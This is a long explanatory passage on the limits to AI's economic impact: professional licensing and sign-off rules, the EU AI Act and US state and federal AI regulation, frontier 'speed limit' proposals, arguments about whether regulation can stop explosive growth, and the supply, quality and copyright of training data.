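| Reviews one case in 20 for 6 minutes | 18 seconds | 200-fold |

If errors force the professional to redo one case in ten from scratch, that adds an average of 6 minutes per case and halves the gain. Checking a sample of cases instead of every case makes an even bigger difference, so the later stages of Utah's pilots matter much more economically than the early ones. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients than today, which no doctor could do while reviewing every decision.

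Total output also depends on how many people are allowed to sign off on work. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%, but first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%, according to figures from the economists Gottlieb and Nicholson quoted by Conversable Economist. This shortage would matter much less if each doctor could handle ten times as many cases, but under a strict sign-off rule the number of doctors would still limit output.

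### How much of the economy the rules cover

Estimates of the share of American workers who need a licence range from a fifth to a quarter. Rinehart and the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, both put it at about a fifth, and the institute finds that it varies from 14% to 27% across states. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that the share rose from 5% in 1960 to 25% by 2020. The US licenses a larger share of its workers than Britain, France or Sweden, but a smaller share than Germany or Japan.

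The law may well keep AI out of less work than these figures suggest. A licence usually reserves only certain acts, so a licensed architect can leave the drawings to AI and approve them personally. If a fifth of jobs need a licence and the law reserves a quarter of the working time in those jobs, licensing blocks AI from about 5% of all work. In many licensed trades, such as barbering, machines can't yet do the work, so the law isn't what keeps AI out at present.

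But the law can also block AI in jobs that need no licence, which may include deciding on insurance coverage. Supermarket cashiers need no licence either, yet Rhode Island requires one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. Approval rules delay drugs and aircraft regardless of who makes them. A small task reserved for licensed workers can also delay much unlicensed work, as when a building site waits for an engineer's signature. The share of licensed jobs is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of work that the law closes to AI.

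Licensing also slows people who want to change jobs. R Street cites a study of industrial robots which found that looser licensing could offset more than 90% of the harm that exposure to automation does to workers' chances of moving up in income. Robots replaced different workers from those AI is likely to affect, so the exact figure may not carry over, but a displaced office worker who wants to become a nurse or an electrician also faces licensing requirements.

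### Policy as the main limit on large sectors

Dourado argues that politics, not technology, holds back the largest sectors of the economy. Land-use policy is the main cause of high housing costs in big cities. New power lines, mines and solar farms face years of permits and lawsuits. Crew rules and a ban on supersonic flight over land have held back transport, and expensive trials have held back the health sector. Computers and the internet did not remove these obstacles, and Dourado sees no reason to think AI will. Dourado does expect AI to disrupt media, which needs hardly any permission but makes up only about 2% of world output.

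Dourado's argument is broader than Rinehart's, since a zoning law restricts building whether people or robots lay the bricks. Dourado expects stagnation to continue "no matter how good AI models get" unless policy changes, so the argument does not depend on the weakness of 2023's models. For example, the internet let buyers find houses themselves, yet in 2023 estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes.

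Many of these limits are looser than they look. Laws that require a signature seldom set a minimum review time, so a doctor who approves 100 drafts an hour instead of 10 raises the limit on output from ten times the former rate to a hundred times. The rule then barely slows the work, but it also protects nobody. Liability discourages this, because a person who signs without reading risks losing their licence if something goes wrong.

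Rules also change. Licensing boards resisted telemedicine for years but relented during the COVID-19 pandemic, though doctors must still be licensed in the patient's state. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban on supersonic flight that Dourado complained about. The same month, the federal railroad regulator had 57 deregulatory efforts under way, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article hostile to the plan, reports that a year later CSX planned to cut human track inspections after a federal waiver. Officials can grant a waiver far faster than a legislature can rewrite a licensing law, so rules that allow waivers are likely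 to loosen first.

Pressure to repeal such rules should grow as AI improves and the rules become more costly. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a commenter argues that excessive regulation matters when output grows by 2% or 3% a year but probably won't at 20% or 30%. This assumes that growth can reach such rates despite regulation, which Dourado disputes. The same discussion includes a suggestion that language models could write letters supporting housing projects and automate the assessment of new bills, though the commenter concedes that opponents could use the same tools.

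The people whom a rule protects also gain more from it as AI improves. If the law requires a person's signature on a service that AI could otherwise provide almost free, those allowed to sign can charge a great deal for it, and will have both the money and the motive to defend the law. Patients and other customers would gain more in total from its repeal, but each of them has less at stake and they are harder to organise. One state's experience may persuade them more than any general argument. If Utah's patients get safe prescription renewals for $4, legislators elsewhere will find the old rule harder to defend, but a few serious injuries in Utah could strengthen it for years.

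## Rules aimed at AI itself, and whether they can hold

In the 2020s, lawmakers have begun to regulate AI directly, adding to the older licensing and approval rules. Some of the new laws put duties on companies that sell or use AI systems. Other measures, most of them still proposals, would slow the development of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most extensive of these laws. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Many of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive decisions in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rest are part of products that already have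 to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The seller of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for errors and bias, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses it must assign competent staff to that oversight. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to check whether its data put women at a disadvantage, and an employer would need someone with the authority to overrule the rankings. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision. Oversight will take little staff time if regulators accept checks on a sample of cases, but if they expect a review of each case, it will limit output in the same way as a required signature.

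These high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them in July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

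The amendment's preamble attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out what adequate oversight means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first AI Act standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The law will reach full effect seven years after the European Commission proposed it in 2021.

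Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. The main duties did survive, but lawmakers narrowed the law a little, so that AI in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users or makes a service more efficient. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design later changes significantly or public authorities use it. This exemption favors companies that launch early, though it helps less with AI than with most products because developers replace their models so often.

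The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so the cost of complying with them can only be estimated. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk uses. At the top of that range, a bank that built its own system to assess a million loan applications would pay about 4 cents per application, while a small lender with 500 applications would pay about €81. Costs of this size would not stop a large firm, but they could persuade a small one to keep doing the work by hand.

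### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products reached Europeans long after Americans, and one was temporarily unavailable in Italy. Companies or regulators attributed this to privacy law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms.

| Product | Delay or interruption | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about 4 weeks in 2023 | GDPR |
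| Google's chatbot Bard | Nearly 4 months after its US launch in March 2023 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 5 months after its US launch in October 2024 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's AI assistant | About 18 months after its US launch in September 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | Withheld in the 2024 and 2025 releases | GDPR |

Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said that without this data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. The next month it said it would withhold its image-reading models from Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable.

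Companies that oppose a law have a motive to blame it for delays that would have happened anyway. Apple said in June 2024 that the Digital Markets Act would delay Apple Intelligence, a set of writing and image tools, in Europe. The claim is plausible, because Apple offered the same tools in October 2024 on European Macs, which the Act's platform rules do not cover. But when the tools reached European iPhones in spring 2025, Apple also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language even without the Act.

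Apart from Meta's image-reading models, all these products reached or returned to European users within about a year and a half. These delays matter to the companies and their customers, but they are far too short to keep a whole economy from benefiting from AI. EU law also cannot explain why AI use is much more common among Danish businesses than Romanian ones, since the same rules apply in both countries.

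### American law in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law on AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but that six months later they were increasingly doing so.

A state law can change a lot before it affects anyone, as Colorado's did. In 2024 the state passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disfavour people because of traits such as race or sex. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, legislators replaced it with a version due to start on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the new law focuses more on the outcomes of AI systems than on the technology. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over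 the original law in April, and enforcement was still on hold in October, according to Mills (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

Other states have chosen lighter requirements. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety of frontier models, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Rules like these add paperwork and legal risk but do not reserve any work for people.

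In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it.

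The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in Lawfare, suggests that their victory could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so a strict federal law is unlikely before January 2029 unless the president changes position or many Republicans support it.

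### Proposals to slow frontier development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing of the frontier. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

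The speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the older one. Suppose a company normally takes 180 days to develop each model, and each new model lets its researchers work twice as fast as the last. During a 90-day wait, they would do the work that would take 45 days with the new model, so the next model would arrive 45 days late. Developing ten models this way would take about 6.2 years instead of 4.9. If each new model made research five times as fast, the delay would be 72 days per model.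 With Anthropic's 14-day wait and a twofold speed-up, it would be 7 days.

Such a wait would delay stronger AI, but businesses could still use existing models. An insurer that has barely begun to use the models of 2025 would hardly notice if the 2028 models came out a few months late.

Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a race that close, a company that waits long on its own risks falling behind. In early November Anthropic was still developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group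 says* (ABC News, 2026).

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. After an earlier Anthropic proposal, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because competitors such as Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic has since delayed its own training, but no law or agreement has slowed the industry as a whole.

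Permits and local opposition can delay AI data centres and their power supply. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by building elsewhere or installing their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. Congress has been slow to respond even to data centres' effect on household electricity bills. In September 2026 the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

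### Why regulation might fail to prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay the economic impact of AI, but think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They consider three methods a government could use: limits on training, bans on particular uses, and intellectual property law.

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect that governments could for some time enforce limits on training runs above about 10^27 arithmetic operations. Bans on certain uses of AI would leave some tasks to people. A broad reading of copyright law could keep data from developers and make AI less profitable, which would reduce investment.

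They doubt that limits on training could last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They cite estimates from computer vision that better methods halve the computation needed every 9 to 16 months, and an estimate that the price of computation halves every two and a half years. If both trends continued for ten years, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost between about $6,000 and $350,000. A government trying to prevent this training would then have to watch thousands of small firms and universities instead of a few large companies. In principle, the cost could fall much further, because the human brain shows that human-level ability needs no more energy or data than one person uses.

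Governments would also have strong reasons not to enforce the limits. AI that could do most human work might multiply a country's output many times and give it a decisive military advantage. An agreement to limit AI would have to last for decades across most of the world, but every country would gain by breaking it while its rivals kept to it.

For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Countries have cooperated to limit nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have still spread. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead, whereas one that gives up advanced AI might have no substitute and could be at a rival's mercy.

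They also draw on Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. Britain banned the export of important machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. One of them, Samuel Slater, memorised the design of cotton-spinning machines and helped found the American textile industry. By the 1840s Britain had given up the bans.

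Erdil and Besiroglu found no compelling evidence that governments could have done more than delay earlier revolutions in production. They admit that few past technologies are comparable, and they don't rule out that AI will be different.

### Where the argument is weaker

Cheaper training makes limits on training harder to enforce but does little to weaken bans on particular uses. An inspector can check whether a doctor signed a prescription without knowing who trained the AI or how many chips it took. Licensing laws have lasted for decades partly because they apply to hospitals, banks and other organisations that cannot easily hide what they do.

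Britain's export bans were meant to stop foreigners from using a technology, but British law was more effective at restricting use at home. From 1865 a person had to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, at first with a red flag, and the speed limit was 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Parliament lifted these restrictions for light vehicles only in 1896, ten years after Carl Benz patented a practical petrol car in Germany, so the law held back British motoring for about a decade.

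Rules that differ between countries could therefore greatly reduce growth in the stricter countries while slowing world growth much less. Suppose one country with a quarter of world output lets AI do almost anything and grows by 50% a year, while strict rules keep growth everywhere else at 3%. World output initially grows by about 15% a year. But the permissive country soon makes up most of the world economy, and world growth passes 30% in the fifth year. To prevent explosive growth, strict rules would have to hold in every country large enough to produce it alone.

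The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports Erdil and Besiroglu less than it first appears to. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could build them. If advanced AI spread that slowly, most of the world would go without it for decades. The main reason to expect AI to spread faster is that anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, while bombs need rare materials that inspectors can trace.

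Nuclear power shows that rich countries can hold back a valuable technology for decades. From the late 1970s until 2013, no American company began building a reactor that it went on to finish, even though France got most of its electricity from nuclear power for much of that period. Regulation was only one cause, along with high interest rates, slow growth in demand and badly managed projects. Erdil and Besiroglu would answer that AI is worth far more than cheaper electricity. But voters can't easily see gains they have never had, so if strict rules come early enough, the pressure to repeal them may stay weak.

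A serious accident could strengthen that resistance, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that large, visible failures of AI might frighten people into action. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, nuclear power supplied almost 30% of Japan's electricity. By September 2013 every Japanese reactor was shut down, and by the end of 2025 only 14 of the original 54 had restarted. Many Americans already distrust AI. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI systems and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

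An accident would probably hold AI back for longer if it happened early, while a ban was still affordable. Japan was able to replace its reactors with imported gas and coal after the Fukushima accident, at a high but bearable cost. In 2026 most firms could likewise stop using AI and go back to their old methods within weeks. A ban would be far more expensive once they had reorganised around AI and lost the old skills.

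## The supply and quality of training data

A shortage of good data can hold AI back even where the law lets it do a task. General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT learn mainly from public text. Around 2022, researchers began to warn that this text would run out within a few years, and by late 2026 the largest models may be using most of it. The models are still improving, partly because developers have found other things to train them on.

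### How data limits a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". When the model is given the first three words, its loss on the last one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and 25% gives 1.39. The model's overall loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a test text.

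Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

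Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.28), which shrinks it by about 18%. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in the original fit and re-estimated its constants. They put the exponent, β, at about 0.37. With that value, doubling the data shrinks the term by 22%, and halving the term takes nearly seven times as much text.

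Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is about 1.94, made up of an irreducible 1.69, about 0.08 from the model's limited size and about 0.16 from its limited data. A bigger model would reduce only the size term, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.85.

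### What makes data good

The formula counts every token equally, but a trillion tokens of advertising improve a model far less than a trillion tokens of textbooks. Developers therefore remove duplicates and filter out junk before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a popular collection of web text. Models trained without the duplicates repeated memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

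In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues tested whether filtering training data improves a model. They had a language model grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a less compute-intensive program to imitate the grades. They used this program to remove about 92% of a 15-trillion-token collection. They then trained the same small model twice, on 350 billion tokens from the full collection and on the same number from the filtered one. Filtering raised the model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests, so the gains are proportionally larger when measured from that baseline.

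Better data has contributed more to pretraining progress than better model design, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good, and that many improvements in model design made large training runs possible, a benefit that a small-scale experiment cannot measure.

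Some systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs marked with what they show, and those labels have to be correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. With that many errors in a test, it is hard to distinguish a system that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time, a difference that could determine whether the system is allowed to be used in medicine or aviation.

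Missing data on rare cases is harder to fix than duplicates or wrong labels, because the material may not exist. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Letting a model look up documents while it answers helps a good deal, but only if somebody has written the fact down. A model with a low average loss can therefore still be seriously weak on unusual cases, which take up much of an expert's time. Heavy filtering could make this worse by discarding the only page on a topic.

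### The forecast that text would run out

*Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, after other researchers had shown that well-filtered web pages could train models about as well as books, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. They estimated that the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest models to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that data had already peaked, because there is only one internet.

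Developers use up text faster than they would if they followed the scaling law alone. A small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a larger model of equal ability, so a company with millions of users saves money by training a smaller model for longer. According to Patel and Han, frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as much text for their size as Hoffmann and colleagues would have recommended.

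Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or 5% of the estimated stock. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, though that included text written by other models. Patel and Han write that the largest current models are trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. If so, training sets have grown to roughly the size of the whole stock by 2026, at the early end of the forecast.

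Running out of new text would have a limited effect, because most of the benefit of more text comes early. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the part of the loss due to limited data is 0.163 at 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.084 at 15 trillion and 0.036 at 300 trillion. Another 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.006. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, and the additional text would also contain many rare facts missing from the first 300 trillion. But judged by average loss, text could run out on the forecast date without slowing progress much.

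### Reusing text and writing more of it

The cheapest way round a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran about 400 training runs to find out how quickly repetition loses its value. They fitted this formula:

effective data = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of extra passes through it after the first.

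| Passes through the text | Worth as much as this many times the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much fresh text, but no amount of repetition is better than having about 16 times as much. By the scaling law, 16 times as much data would cut the data term by a little more than half. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so repetition would not add to it.

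Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Much of it rewords existing text. The *Kimi K2* report (2025), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, compared training on repeated text with training on reworded text, using a test of short factual questions. A model trained ten times on the same text answered 23.8% of the questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewordings answered 28.9%. The rewordings contained no new facts, so they must have made the existing ones easier to learn. Rewording therefore helps with facts that appear on only a few pages, but it can't supply facts missing from the original text.

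### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, their mistakes might build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained a second model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The later models were noticeably worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

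When models train on text written by earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one text in 1,000 describes an unusual illness, and each model writes the 1,000 texts that train the next, with topics drawn at random in proportion to their frequency in its own training data. The first batch has a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance of omitting the illness. Once a batch omits it, no later model can learn about it. By the tenth generation, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%, while a topic that began in half of the texts is still common.

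Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can keep their old data. They tested both replacing the data with synthetic data in each generation and adding the synthetic data to everything that came before. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the original. With accumulation, each generation adds less error than the last, and the total stays below about 1.64 times the original (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same pattern.

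Developers keep their old data, which is a convincing reason to expect that training on synthetic text won't cause outright model collapse. But synthetic text may still be less useful than human text. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some settings even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result assumes that the synthetic text differs systematically from human text and that nobody filters it. Developers do filter it, and they can remove most of the errors where a program can check the text, as with computer code.

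### Learning from checkable answers

A model can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The method is attractive when human text is scarce because nobody has to write out solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek described an early success. They gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers but no worked examples of human reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

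AI models can become more capable without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and its later o3 had a score of 149, although their pretraining loss was roughly the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. A program can test code or a mathematical proof in seconds, but it can't easily evaluate a marketing plan. Developers pay experts to build training tasks for some of this other work, so the constraint becomes the experts' time rather than the supply of text. Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, because a model can't learn this way if it never produces a right answer.

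### What happened to loss in 2026

OpenAI has published the best public evidence on whether pretraining has stalled. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17% a year in the second. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

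So a shortage of data, even of good books and papers, had not stopped pretraining from improving by late 2026. But the stock of human text could still be running out, because the loss figures don't separate the effect of more human text from that of larger models, better methods or synthetic data. The scaling law suggests that extra text was not the main cause of the improvement. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, increasing the training data from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05, much less than the loss of OpenAI's models fell between February and November. The comparison is rough, since the constants come from older models and different text.

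OpenAI measured the loss on its own unpublished code. Code is a poor test for a shortage of human text, because developers can generate more code and check whether it runs. Newer models also train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on law or medicine. Ivanov tested this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Models with a low loss on code also had a low loss on web pages and other text, so the choice of test text may matter less than critics feared. However, the link was weaker for some collections of text, and OpenAI's models may differ from the ones Ivanov tested.

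The acceleration may also be partly a recovery from a bad period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, which is about twice the earlier pace rather than seven times. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and that Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 is less clear.

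OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless the company corrected for this, the figures understate its progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. Techkoll adds that two indices that each combine many tests of models' abilities into one score show no matching jump.

How much a real data limit would slow AI depends on how much of its progress comes from pretraining. Pachocki thinks that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. In Ivanov's figures, open-weight models with the same pretraining loss improved by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index,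 one of the combined indices, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, progress would continue at about half speed even if loss stopped falling. A shortage of text would slow progress less than that, because better methods could still lower the loss.

Methods for improving training data may advance faster once AI helps to develop them. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past progress on data came from testing different collections to see which worked best. Automated researchers could run such tests, but they could not add to the supply of human-written text on the internet.

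### Copyright and the price of text

Text that anyone can read online may still be under copyright. American courts have to decide whether training on it is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use and that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. In September Anthropic agreed to settle the case by paying $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and destroying the pirated files.

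Other judges have been less favourable to AI developers. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's decision, but only because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought that training on protected books without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where Ross used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal decisions to build a rival search tool. A Munich court found in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs.

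The largest developers can afford the sums paid so far. Anthropic's settlement was about 12% of the $13 billion it raised from investors in the same month. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for its posts, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly $91 billion that Google's parent company spent on data centres and other capital in 2025. OpenAI's reported deal with the publisher News Corp is worth about $50 million a year. A hundred deals of that size would cost $5 billion a year, which the largest developers could still afford but a university or a small company could not.

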